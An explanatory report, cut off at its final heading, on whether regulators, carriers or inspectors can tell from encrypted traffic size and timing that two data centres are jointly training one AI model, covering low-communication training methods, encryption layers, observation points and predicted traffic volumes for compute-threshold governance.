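# Traffic Timing and Encrypted Network Metadata as Evidence of AI Training Across Data Centres

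## Training across several data centres and what encryption leaves visible

Developers train a large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, on thousands of specialised chips working on the same model at once. Those chips used to sit in one data centre, but some of the largest training runs now span several. The sites must exchange long lists of numbers throughout the run, which can last months. Operators normally encrypt this traffic, which hides the numbers but usually leaves visible where each transfer came from, where it went, when it happened and how big it was. An outsider with such records for two data centres can try to work out whether they are training one model together.

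A *site* is one data centre, with its own building and external network links. The *operator* runs the computers at a site and knows what they are doing. The *observer*, who may be a regulator, a telecoms carrier or an inspector, has to infer what the computers are doing. *Traffic metadata* is everything about a transmission except its content.

### How two sites train one model

A neural network turns an input into an output using a fixed procedure and a long list of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. In each *training step*, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out in which direction and how strongly a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The result is the *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter. The computer then changes every parameter slightly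 in the direction that lowers the error. Large runs repeat this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, according to Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs.

The usual way to spread this work over two sites is *data-parallel training*. Sites A and B start with identical full copies of the model, and each processes half of the batch. If A computes a gradient of 0.4 for one parameter and B computes 0.2, the copies would diverge if each site applied its own gradient. Instead, the sites exchange gradients and both apply the average, 0.3. The copies stay identical, and the next step can begin. This operation, called *all-reduce*, combines the gradients from every copy and returns the result to all of them. Seferis and Fist (2026) explain in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance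 is Likely Feasible* that in practice it works in layers, with the chips within each server adding up their gradients before the servers add up theirs.

The size and frequency of the exchanges in this scheme matter to an observer. At every step, often only seconds apart, the sites exchange an amount of data on the order of the model's own size. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

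*Low-communication training* gets around this by letting the copies drift apart between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site takes many training steps alone, then sends only the change in its parameters since the last exchange. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 on both sites, and after 100 steps it is 0.90 on site A and 0.94 on site B. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so in the simplest version both sites restart from 0.92. DiLoCo itself treats the average change as a gradient and feeds it to a second optimiser, which works better than plain averaging. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows as more copies take part. Going from one copy to eight reduces performance about as much as dividing the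 training compute by 1.5.

The time between two exchanges is the *synchronisation interval*, and low-communication training can stretch it from seconds to most of an hour. In INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet, the machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent about 7 minutes synchronising. The total volume of traffic falls in proportion to the number of training steps between exchanges, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) points out that peak traffic does not fall, because each exchange still covers the whole model. An observer would see rare, large bursts instead of the near-constant pulse of ordinary data-parallel training.

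The bursts are also specific to one design. A later variant, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at staggered times. The Google team's own version goes further and doesn't require sites to keep in step. Each site trains at its own speed and trades updates with a central synchroniser, which merges them once a minimum number of sites have delivered theirs. This is meant to stop one broken machine from stalling all the others, but it also means that two sites can belong to the same run without sending each other anything directly.

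### Why developers split runs

Developers spread training across several data centres mostly because of electricity. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that through one grid connection, and land and permits add to the difficulty. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Meta, reports that energy demand and grid limits compel the company to spread training over several buildings and regions. Meta has trained across buildings since Llama 4. Its engineers route the data-parallel exchange over the links between buildings because it tolerates delay and limited bandwidth better than other training traffic does.

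Another reason to train across several data centres is to use existing hardware. A company with two medium-sized clusters may prefer to join them now rather than wait for one big one, and Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind and Meta study these methods partly to reuse older chips.

Training across several sites is ordinary engineering, so an observer who finds such a run cannot infer from it whether the developer has something to hide.

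### Why an outsider would want to know

Several laws and proposals attach duties to the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that this measure is appealing because it roughly tracks a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before the model exists, and third parties such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds.

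| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Consequence above it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident-reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developer had to report the run and its risk management | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
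| Treaty proposal associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²⁴ | Ban on the training run | Proposal only |

All the computation used to train a model counts towards the European threshold, even if it is split across data centres. The European Commission's *Article 51* page refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. If two sites each contribute 6 × 10²⁴ operations to one model, the run totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold, but anyone who examines the sites one at a time sees two runs that fall short of it. Declaring the run solves this problem. Erben and colleagues accordingly treat checking a declared figure and checking that no run goes undeclared as separate tasks, and only the second gives a reason to study traffic between sites.

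Inspectors who count chips or buildings face the same gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That many chips are hard to miss in one place, but distributed training would let a developer use 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and inspectors who looked only for very large sites would overlook all 20. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, raises the same concern about hundreds of small sites, where satellite images help little and inspectors have to turn to electricity meters.

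Epoch AI is less worried about a few big companies linking a few big data centres, since everyone can see where those are. But knowing that two sites exist, and even that both are busy, doesn't show whether they are working on one model or two, which the thresholds depend on.

Seferis and Fist use the term *compute structuring* for deliberately splitting a training run to stay under a legal threshold, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Their proposed check adds together the compute of any workloads that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the sum crosses the threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection. They prefer some unneeded inspections to a missed run. They are optimistic about the check, partly because they expect the exchanges to form a recognisable pattern by coming at regular intervals. Two of their assumptions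 are open to some doubt. The first is that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, which would make any exchange suspicious. Meta's practice shows how much legitimate training traffic now leaves the building. The second is that cloud providers will pool their records. Kryś and colleagues also think that data volumes and network addresses might reveal a split run, but they expect detection to be hard unless providers share information, and they think developers could probably mask the pattern.

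Shavit distinguishes a government that oversees its own companies from countries that check one another's compliance with an agreement. The stakes are higher between countries, and there is less cooperation. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes one possible aim of such an agreement, confirming that nobody is training new large models. One mechanism would cap the bandwidth between groups of chips, on the assumption that large-scale training needs sustained heavy traffic and that running a finished model needs far less. Progress in low-communication training is the main threat to that assumption.

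### What encryption leaves

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An observer who copies every packet of an encrypted gradient exchange cannot read the numbers in it, but can still see each packet's length, when it was sent and the address used to deliver it. A twenty-gigabyte transfer remains about twenty gigabytes after encryption. Rahman concludes that any monitoring of training has to work from volume and routing, since the vast majority of internet traffic is now encrypted. Security researchers have long used the size and timing of encrypted packets to identify which website a person is visiting. *FLARE* (2025) notes that this works even against Tor, a network built to hide who is talking to whom, and *FLINT* (2026) adds the direction of each packet to the list of useful clues. Companies also routinely collect coarser records, including *flow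 records*, each of which summarises one stream of packets. *What Network Data Can and Can’t Tell Us About AI Infrastructure*, by the storage provider Backblaze, describes records of which endpoints exchange data, how long the connections last and how much passes between them. The endpoints are the least dependable part of these records, because the address an observer sees may belong to an intermediary.

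### From traffic to training: three inferences

An observer who concludes from such records that two sites are training a model together is claiming that the sites communicate, that their activity is coordinated, and that this coordination consists of exchanging gradients. The evidence for each claim is very different, but an observer can easily move from one to the next without noticing.

Communication between sites is the easiest thing to establish. If flow records show terabytes passing between two addresses, and the observer knows which sites the addresses belong to, there is little doubt that the sites are communicating. It is harder when the traffic goes through an intermediary, such as the central synchroniser in Google's design. The observer then sees each site exchanging data with a third location and has to show that the two flows are related.

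Two sites are coordinated if what happens at one depends on what happens at the other, or if both follow one plan. Timing is the natural evidence of coordination. If bursts of traffic leave site B a fixed interval after bursts leave site A, hundreds of times over, coincidence is a poor explanation, though a common cause could still account for the pattern. For example, two sites that both start a job at two o'clock every night will show a shared rhythm even if they never exchange data.

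Encryption hides whether the data sent between sites are gradients. Timing evidence mainly helps establish whether the sites communicate and whether their activity is coordinated, though it can also make gradient exchange more or less plausible. Bursts that recur at a steady interval, run in both directions and are about the size a large model would require are more consistent with gradient exchange than a single one-way transfer is. But an encrypted gradient looks the same as an encrypted database copy of the same length. The records can provide stronger evidence against joint training than for it. Two sites that exchanged only a few megabytes in a month, across all routes, were almost certainly not averaging the gradients of a large model. Seferis and Fist allow for one exception to this kind of reasoning, in which developers train parts of a model almost independently and join them at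 the end.

As of December 2026, no outsider is publicly known to have identified a cross-site run from traffic alone. Public knowledge of such runs comes from the companies behind them. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers used several data centres, but note that the distances between the sites are not public. The schemes closest to practice need more information than an outsider can see. Seferis and Fist rely on the cloud provider's own records of computation as well as traffic. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, argues that taps on the links between an AI data centre and the outside world are likely viable and would cost under 0.01% of the data centre's price. Both schemes are still proposals. Observers therefore have no published results from real cross-site runs to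 show how often a traffic match is right.

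## Where traffic can be observed and what each observer sees

A transfer between two sites passes through equipment owned by several organisations, and each can keep a different record of it. Suppose site A sends 20 gigabytes to site B. The operator's switches can log which server sent the data and exactly when. A carrier on the route may see only that one port was busier than usual, and a company that owns only the fibre may see nothing. How much an observer can learn depends on the outermost layer of encryption at that point and on how coarsely the equipment there records traffic.

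### What each layer of encryption hides

Networks wrap data in layers. The content sits inside a packet, which carries the internet (IP) addresses of the sender and recipient. The packet sits inside a frame, which carries it across one link between two devices. Encryption can begin at any of these layers, and it hides whatever lies further in.

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts only the content and leaves the source and destination IP addresses readable. This is the easiest case for an observer, because flow records still list each connection separately.

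With an IPsec tunnel, a gateway at site A encrypts whole packets, including their addresses, and sends them inside new packets to a gateway at site B. The only addresses an outsider sees are those of the two gateways, which are usually enough to identify the sites. The tunnel hinders the outsider more by merging a gradient exchange, a nightly backup and the staff's video calls into one stream.

MACsec encrypts the frames on a single link. Someone who splices into the cable can still see the hardware addresses of the two devices, a short security tag, and the length and timing of each frame, but not the IP addresses or anything else inside. The Amazon Web Services guide *MAC Security in Direct Connect* warns that MACsec doesn't provide end-to-end encryption across several links in a row. The device at each junction decrypts the frames and encrypts them again for the next link, so whoever runs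 that device can also see the IP addresses.

Encryption at the optical layer happens in the equipment that turns data into light. It typically sends fixed-size frames back to back, whether or not it has any data to put in them, and encrypts the whole payload, so data and filler look alike. Someone watching the fibre learns that the link is lit and perhaps its capacity.

A link filled to a constant rate in this way gives an outsider no usable timing information. On a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the outsider records 50 gigabytes every second, whether a gradient exchange is at its peak or nothing is happening. Timing evidence consists of changes that line up with changes elsewhere, and this record has none. However long the outsider watches, the record is equally consistent with joint training, separate training and an idle link. The constant rate is not suspicious either, because ordinary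 transport equipment produces it. The traffic's rhythm may still be present in the switch that feeds the link, but observing it requires access to the switch.

### What operators say they encrypt

The large cloud companies encrypt traffic between their sites by default. AWS (2025) says it encrypts all traffic between its data centres before the traffic leaves its buildings. Between regions, AWS encrypts customer traffic twice, once at the level of the customer's virtual network and again at what it calls the physical layer. It is unclear from that term whether an outsider could still tell busy periods from idle ones.

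Microsoft encrypts customer traffic between its Azure data centres with MACsec by default. According to Microsoft's *Double encryption* page, the network hardware does this at full link speed with no measurable increase in delay, so an operator has little performance reason to switch it off. MACsec on its own would leave the size and timing of bursts visible on the fibre.

Google Cloud uses its own protocol, PSP, to encrypt traffic within and between data centres, with a separate key for each connection. Google's description of this encryption excludes the specialised links that join AI chips inside its supercomputers. Those links stay within a site, but the exclusion still matters because all three companies describe how they protect cloud customers' data, and a company's own training network may follow different rules.

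Encryption is less consistent on rented connections. Microsoft doesn't by default encrypt ExpressRoute, its service for private connections between a customer's network and Azure. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* describes an option that protects only the stretch between the customer's router and Google's edge. NEXTDC, which rents out data-centre space in Australia, has begun adding MACsec to its network between sites, starting with the busiest routes in and between Sydney and Melbourne, according to its article *Why data centre connectivity needs encryption for data in flight*. An observer therefore can't assume one standard level of encryption. On a cable between two sites of a large cloud company, an observer can realistically hope to see the size and timing of the traffic, and to infer the endpoints from where the cable goes.

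### Six places to observe from

The operator has the best view. Its switches count the bytes on every port, export flow records and can copy whole packets to an analyser. It also has the encryption keys and the job schedule, so it doesn't need to infer anything. An outside observer gets these records only if the operator agrees to share them or the law compels it to. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission demand information from a model's developer. The weakness of such evidence is that it comes from the party under suspicion.

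Companies at the other end of a connection also have records of its traffic. At the end of 2025, Backblaze found that its traffic with *neoclouds*, companies that rent out AI chips, consisted of sustained, very large transfers between relatively few endpoints. It also warned against inferring causes from such patterns. Traffic may cluster in one region simply because chips were available there.

A cloud provider can compare traffic across its customers. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Azure Virtual Network encryption* mentions flow logs that show encrypted and unencrypted flows between virtual machines. Such cloud logs commonly group traffic into windows of one to ten minutes. The provider also knows which account rents each machine, which an observer on the cable can't see. But it has records from both sites only if the customer rents both from it. Otherwise providers would have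 to pool their records, as Seferis and Fist assume they will. Contracts and privacy law limit what a provider may do with customer logs, and competitors would probably want a legal mandate before sharing them.

A carrier's view of traffic depends on the service it sells. If the customer rents an Ethernet service, the carrier's own switches count the frames and bytes that enter and leave, so the carrier can see large bursts even when MACsec encrypts the traffic. If the customer rents a *wavelength*, one colour of light on the carrier's fibre, the carrier may monitor little more than signal quality. Carriers commonly read their port counters every five minutes, partly because they bill from those readings. They may use such data to run their networks, but disclosing it is more restricted. In the United States, the ordinary court order for collecting addressing data in real time must relate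 to a criminal investigation, and checking whether a developer has crossed a reporting threshold normally isn't one. EU privacy rules require carriers on public networks to erase or anonymise traffic data that they no longer need. A regulator would probably need a new legal power to obtain carriers' records for checking reporting thresholds.

The owner of unlit, or dark, fibre sees even less. It rents out only the fibre, and the customer attaches its own equipment at both ends, so the owner has no packet or counter data. Its lease records do identify the tenant and the route, which establishes that one company has a private link between A and B, a fact that traffic records may leave uncertain. Measuring traffic timing would require physically splicing into the fibre, with either the tenant's consent or a legal power to intercept, and optical encryption could still leave only a constant light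 signal to observe.

An internet exchange is one or more shared switches where separate networks hand traffic to each other. Exchanges typically keep total volumes for each member's port and a small sample of packets. Their rules and the law govern who may see these records. The larger difficulty is that the relevant traffic may never pass through an exchange. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single company can train across a few data centres over private lines without using the internet. AWS likewise keeps its traffic between regions on its own backbone. For a large company's sites, the absence of traffic at an exchange is therefore very weak evidence against joint training. Traffic from an internet-based run like INTELLECT-1 is more likely to be visible at an exchange.

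An inspector can place a tap where cables leave the building and record every packet on those cables with a precise timestamp. Installing the tap requires physical access, and therefore the operator's consent, a statute or a treaty. The inspector must also make sure that no cable bypasses the tap.

| Observer | Endpoints | Size and timing | Usual time resolution | Access depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
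| Operator's switches | Individual machines and jobs | Yes | Down to single packets | Operator's consent or a legal demand |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts and their machines | Yes | About 1–10 minutes | Contracts and privacy law |
| Carrier, Ethernet service | The customer's ports | Yes, as a total for each port | Often 5 minutes | Telecoms law |
| Carrier, wavelength service | The two ends of the wavelength | Often only that the link is up | Usually none | Telecoms law |
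| Owner of unlit fibre | Tenant and route, from the lease | No | None | Lease; interception power for a splice |
| Internet exchange | Member networks, and IP addresses that encryption leaves visible | Only for traffic that crosses the exchange | Minutes for totals; samples between | Membership rules or a legal demand |
| Inspector's tap | The site at least; machines if the tap sits behind the decryption point | Yes, unless the link runs at a constant rate | Under a microsecond | Consent, statute or treaty |

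### What coarse records destroy

Even where timing is visible in principle, the record may not preserve it. One cause is *aggregation*, where many jobs share a link. If the other traffic on a link swings by 40 gigabits per second from minute to minute, a job that adds 5 is lost in the variation, while a job that adds 200 stands out. Encryption with IPsec or MACsec makes this worse because it leaves only the total, with no information in the record for dividing it, whereas under TLS the observer can still pick out the flows between two addresses.

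*Packet sampling* still lets an observer estimate the size and timing of a large transfer. Busy switches often record only one packet in several thousand, because recording all of them would take too many resources. The 20-gigabyte transfer in the earlier example consists of about 13 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If the switch samples one in 10,000 at random, it records about 1,300 of them, which is enough to estimate the transfer's size to within about 3%. If the transfer lasts ten seconds, the samples are 7 or 8 milliseconds apart on average, so its start and end can be estimated quite well. But sampling loses the spacing of individual packets and nearly all small messages. A ten-packet signal for site B to begin has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the record.

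Five-minute byte counters lose much more timing information. Each reading gives only the total since the last one, not when the bytes moved. If two sites exchange gradients every ten seconds, each reading covers 30 exchanges and the graph is flat. Regular readings generally can't recover a cycle shorter than two intervals, which is ten minutes here. INTELLECT-1's cycle of roughly 45 minutes would still be visible, because it spans nine readings and each seven-minute burst would raise two or three of them. The counters also record overall volume, so if they cover every route, they can show that two sites exchanged too little data for joint training.

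*Clock error* matters when the records come from two places. Equipment that sets its clock over an ordinary network is typically accurate to within milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so if two clocks disagree by 20 milliseconds, the observer can't tell which site sent first. A constant error otherwise does little harm, since it only shifts one record relative to the other. Drift is worse. An uncorrected clock that runs fast by ten parts per million gains almost a second a day and about 26 seconds in a month. Over a month of data, that would make a ten-second rhythm unrecognisable but barely affect a 45-minute one.

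### Taps for verifying AI data centres

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements would rather install instruments than depend on existing records. A network tap copies traffic without disrupting it. On optical fibre, the simplest kind is a splitter that diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to a recorder. Existing equipment can timestamp traffic precisely enough that time resolution is not a constraint. nacicankaya notes that the German stock exchange already uses dozens of tapping devices to timestamp trades, and that one commercial model has a timestamp precision of 100 picoseconds.

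Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world *north-south*, and traffic among the machines inside *east-west*. Gradient exchange is normally east-west. When a training run spans two sites, part of that exchange has to travel between them, so an inspector can observe it at the north-south boundary without access to the chips. The inspector's taps must cover the private links between sites as well as the ordinary internet connections.

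North-south taps are also far cheaper. nacicankaya starts from 256 chips serving a chatbot, which produce about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At 250 bytes per token, mostly overhead, that is under 1 gigabit per second. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, nacicankaya prices equipment for 100 times as much traffic, 60 terabits per second, at $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of a $9.3 billion data centre.

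That estimate covers only parts, not the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the tap. Its starting figure also excludes training traffic, though the hundredfold margin is probably large enough to cover it. A model with 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has a gradient of about 1.3 terabytes. Sending that every ten seconds takes roughly 1 terabit per second, which is more than the whole chatbot estimate but far below 60 terabits per second.

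East-west taps face much heavier traffic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, calculate that a single tap on the links between servers or chips would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. They expect taps on individual chips to be very difficult, because installing them would mean modifying some of the fastest and most proprietary connections in the industry. Taps between servers are easier to build but reveal less. nacicankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link that leaves a group of 256 chips and recording one randomly chosen link at a time, and estimates that this would add about 0.2% to the cost of the data centre, or up to 1.5% for taps deeper inside. Splitters don't work on copper, and manufacturers are using copper to connect larger and larger groups of chips, which makes the outer taps relatively more important.

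Tests of the recording hardware are at an early stage. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports bench tests of whether one server could compute a short fingerprint of every frame on a 400-gigabit link. The server kept up when frames were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not at the minimum of 64 bytes, where a full link would carry about 595 million frames per second. Bulk transfers such as gradient exchanges tend to use large frames, which are the easier case. A server for every link would still take up a lot of space.

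Proposals differ on how much encryption limits what an observer can read. nacicankaya's April 2026 note assumes that providers usually remove TLS before traffic reaches the data centre, so much of what crosses the boundary is already readable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published that June by the same researcher and several co-authors (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), assumes that traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the site's outer router, and therefore places the tap behind the point where the site decrypts it. If the machines inside also encrypt their messages to each other, the operator keeps the keys so that an inspector can have the hashed traffic logs checked later. The cloud companies' own descriptions fit the June paper's assumption better.

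An operator can't always keep the keys, because some chips can run work in a sealed mode, often called confidential computing, that hides the keys from the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest either a limited disclosure of keys, confined to chips that the operator oversees, or not using the feature in normal operation. nacicankaya considers this a future problem, since most leading AI systems don't yet encrypt the links between their chips. An observer who wants only size and timing doesn't need the keys, and a tap on the encrypted side of the boundary works almost as well as one inside it. The tap inside also shows the addresses of individual machines, which may help the observer separate one job from another.

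The June design could make timing analysis harder. To prevent an operator from smuggling out results by varying the gaps between packets, its device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The 10-millisecond delay used in the design's calculations wouldn't hide a burst that lasts for minutes, because the number of packets released would still rise and fall. But the design also includes a proposal to fix the number of packets that each connection sends in every interval. Each connection would then run at a constant rate while it stayed open, and an observer further along the cable couldn't see the rhythm within it.

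## The traffic a cross-site training run should produce

To recognise joint training from the size and timing of traffic between two sites, an observer needs to know what traffic it would produce. A training run repeats the same exchange thousands of times, and the model's size largely determines how much data each exchange moves. The observer can therefore use simple arithmetic to predict the traffic and compare the prediction with what was recorded.

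### How much data an exchange moves

A common way to carry out an all-reduce is to arrange the sites in a ring. Each of the K sites cuts its gradient into K equal pieces. In the first round, every site sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on in the next round. After K − 1 rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece. Another K − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every site has all of them.

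Each site has then sent 2(K − 1) pieces, and each piece is 1/K of the gradient. If the model has P parameters and each value takes up b bytes, the volume V that a site sends per exchange is

V = 2 × (K − 1)/K × P × b

and the site receives the same amount. With two sites, the fraction comes to one. Site A sends half of its gradient to B, B sends the other half of its own to A, and each returns the half it has finished, so each has sent the equivalent of one full gradient. With four sites the figure is one and a half gradients, and it stays below two however many sites take part. An observer who doesn't know the number of sites can still predict the volume to within a factor of two.

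The formula applies when the chips within each site combine their gradients before sending data to the other site. If the software instead connects the machines at both sites in a single ring, the link between the sites carries nearly two gradients' worth of data in each direction.

The number of bytes per value is harder to guess, because developers can round the values before sending them. Epoch AI describes 32 bits (four bytes) as typical, while INTELLECT-1 used 8. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reports no loss of performance at 4 bits, or half a byte, in models with around a billion parameters. Sending only some of the values did noticeably more harm in the same study. Precision alone can therefore change the volume eightfold. An outsider usually doesn't know the model's size either, and can infer only the product of parameter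 count and bytes per value from the traffic. A transfer of 336 gigabytes fits both a model with 671 billion parameters at half a byte each and one with 168 billion at two bytes each.

### From volume to rate and burst length

Dividing the volume by the synchronisation interval gives the average rate in each direction. Dividing it by the link speed gives how long each burst lasts.

If two sites train the earlier model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, in ten-second steps, with an exchange at every step and two bytes per value, each site sends 1.34 terabytes per step, or about 1.1 terabits per second. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses the same model size and step time, but its average rate is about twice as high because it adds sent and received traffic together. An observer has to check whether a record counts one direction or both before comparing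 it with a prediction.

This exchange would take 429 seconds on a link of 25 gigabits per second, so ten-second steps would be impossible and the run would take more than 40 times as long. The observer can therefore use the link's capacity to rule out some training schemes before looking at any timing.

Low-communication training fits the slower link easily. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, at half a byte per value, each site sends 336 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds. The average rate is 2.7 gigabits per second, and each burst lasts about 107 seconds on the 25-gigabit link. Total traffic is 400 times smaller than with an exchange at every step. Douillard and colleagues achieved the same reduction, from 441 terabytes to 1.1, when they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

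The 1,000-second cycle assumes that the chips keep working during the exchange. In the original DiLoCo, they stop and wait for it to finish, so the cycle would be about 1,107 seconds. A faster link would shorten the wait.

In Streaming DiLoCo, the staggered pieces, called *fragments*, each consist of a few layers. Each fragment is still exchanged only once every 100 steps, but because the fragments are staggered, exchanges happen far more often overall. With 20 fragments of equal size, the traffic in the example becomes a 17-gigabyte burst lasting about 5 seconds, repeated every 50 seconds.

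| Scheme | Each site sends | Every | Average rate, each way | Burst on a 25 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 2 bytes per value | 1.34 TB | 10 s | 1.1 Tbit/s | Link too slow |
| Exchange every 100 steps, half a byte per value | 336 GB | 1,000 s | 2.7 Gbit/s | 107 s |
| The same, in 20 staggered fragments | 17 GB | 50 s | 2.7 Gbit/s | 5 s |

Streaming leaves the average traffic rate unchanged but shortens the cycle from 1,000 seconds to 50. A carrier's five-minute counters would show the longer cycle but not the shorter one.

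The rhythm also depends on the link having spare capacity. In both low-communication cases, the 25-gigabit link is busy about 11% of the time, which is the average rate divided by the link speed. On a link of 2.7 gigabits per second, each burst would last until the next one began, and the observer would see steady traffic. A developer might end up with such a link without trying to hide anything. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, even for a model with 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data-parallel training of that model needed about 300 gigabits per second.

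Chips can keep training during an exchange only if the method tolerates late updates. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, which is 50 seconds in the example and more than enough for a 5-second burst. Late updates seem to work much less well when the sites exchange the whole model at once. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a five-step delay without splitting the model into fragments, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. If this holds for larger models, observers should expect either large bursts while both sites stop computing or small, frequent bursts while they continue. Large bursts with uninterrupted computing would be less likely, though other methods may allow them.

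Douillard and colleagues also mention an extreme version in which sites send a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters, which would produce no bursts.

### Exchange through a synchroniser

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which uses a central synchroniser, produces a steadier flow. In the experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the model has 24 fragments and each is exchanged once every 24 steps, so a site sends one fragment and receives another at every step. In the worked example, each site would send 56 gigabytes every ten seconds at two bytes per value, an average of 45 gigabits per second. At half a byte per value, the average would be 11 gigabits per second.

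In one experiment that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, even before the researchers added more variation. If site A finishes a step in 10 seconds and site B takes 11.8, their computing cycles drift out of sync, and no fixed time offset can align them.

The timing of the sites' traffic may still be similar, because the synchroniser sets when the exchanges happen. It requests the same fragment from every site that has reported in time, merges the copies and sends the result to all active sites. Two sites in one run would therefore often upload similar amounts of data at about the same time, and then both receive the merged fragment.

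How closely the uploads coincide depends on the *grace window*, a short extra wait that lets slower sites join a merge. Without it, the synchroniser usually merged updates from one site at a time. Developers have good reason to keep the window, since removing it lowered the average score on image-related tests from 37.0 to 25.7 in the experiment with mixed chips. A run that uses this method well will probably still show some shared timing, but the observer may have to look for it in the traffic between each site and a third location.

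The record also depends on where the operator puts the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and has one part for each group of chips. If each part sits beside its own group, the parts exchange data between sites, and the traffic looks much like a direct all-reduce. If all the parts are in one building, traffic from every site converges there.

The sites do communicate directly when one has been offline for a long time and must copy the current state from another. For the example model, the parameters alone would come to 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, which would take about seven minutes to send over a 25-gigabit link. This traffic is one-way and occurs only when a site rejoins, so it looks very different from the regular exchange.

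### Splitting the model between sites

In *pipeline parallelism*, each site holds some of the model's layers instead of a full copy. Site A runs the examples through the early layers and sends the intermediate results to site B, which finishes the calculation. B then works backwards through its own layers and returns the information A needs to compute its gradients.

In the paper by Li and colleagues, the formula for this traffic includes the amount of text in the batch and the number of values that represent each token inside the model, but not the total number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters like R1, represents each token with 7,168 values between layers. Epoch AI puts the model's batch size at 63 million tokens. At two bytes per value, site A would send about 0.9 terabytes forward in each step, and site B would send the same amount back. That is close to the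 1.34 terabytes in the data-parallel example, so it would be hard to tell from volume which method the sites were using.

The timing is different because a pipeline sends results as soon as a small part of the batch is ready. If the sites sent one 4,096-token sequence at a time, each transfer would be about 59 megabytes, and more than 15,000 of them would cross in each direction per step. Unless it was measured at fine time resolution, the traffic would look nearly continuous, perhaps with a dip at the end of each step while the sites update their parameters.

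An observer can't assume that developers will avoid running a pipeline between sites. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism was the better choice between buildings for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. *Mixture-of-experts* models, including DeepSeek's, use only a few of their many specialised blocks on each token, but training still has to combine the gradients of all the blocks. Adding blocks therefore increases gradient traffic, which makes a pipeline more attractive. Li and colleagues also note that earlier work by Microsoft and academic researchers favoured pipelines for training across distant sites.

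Some later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, produce a different traffic pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer updates the model to favour the better ones. One site can update the model while others generate answers, even with a copy that is a few steps old. INTELLECT-2's training run worked this way and used more than 800 machines to generate answers. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. The updating site sends out new parameters, and the others return little more than text. Each new copy of the example model would be 1.34 terabytes, and only a small fraction of that amount would come back. The sites are training one model together, but their traffic looks much like the delivery of a finished model to a site that serves customers.

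### What to look for in a record

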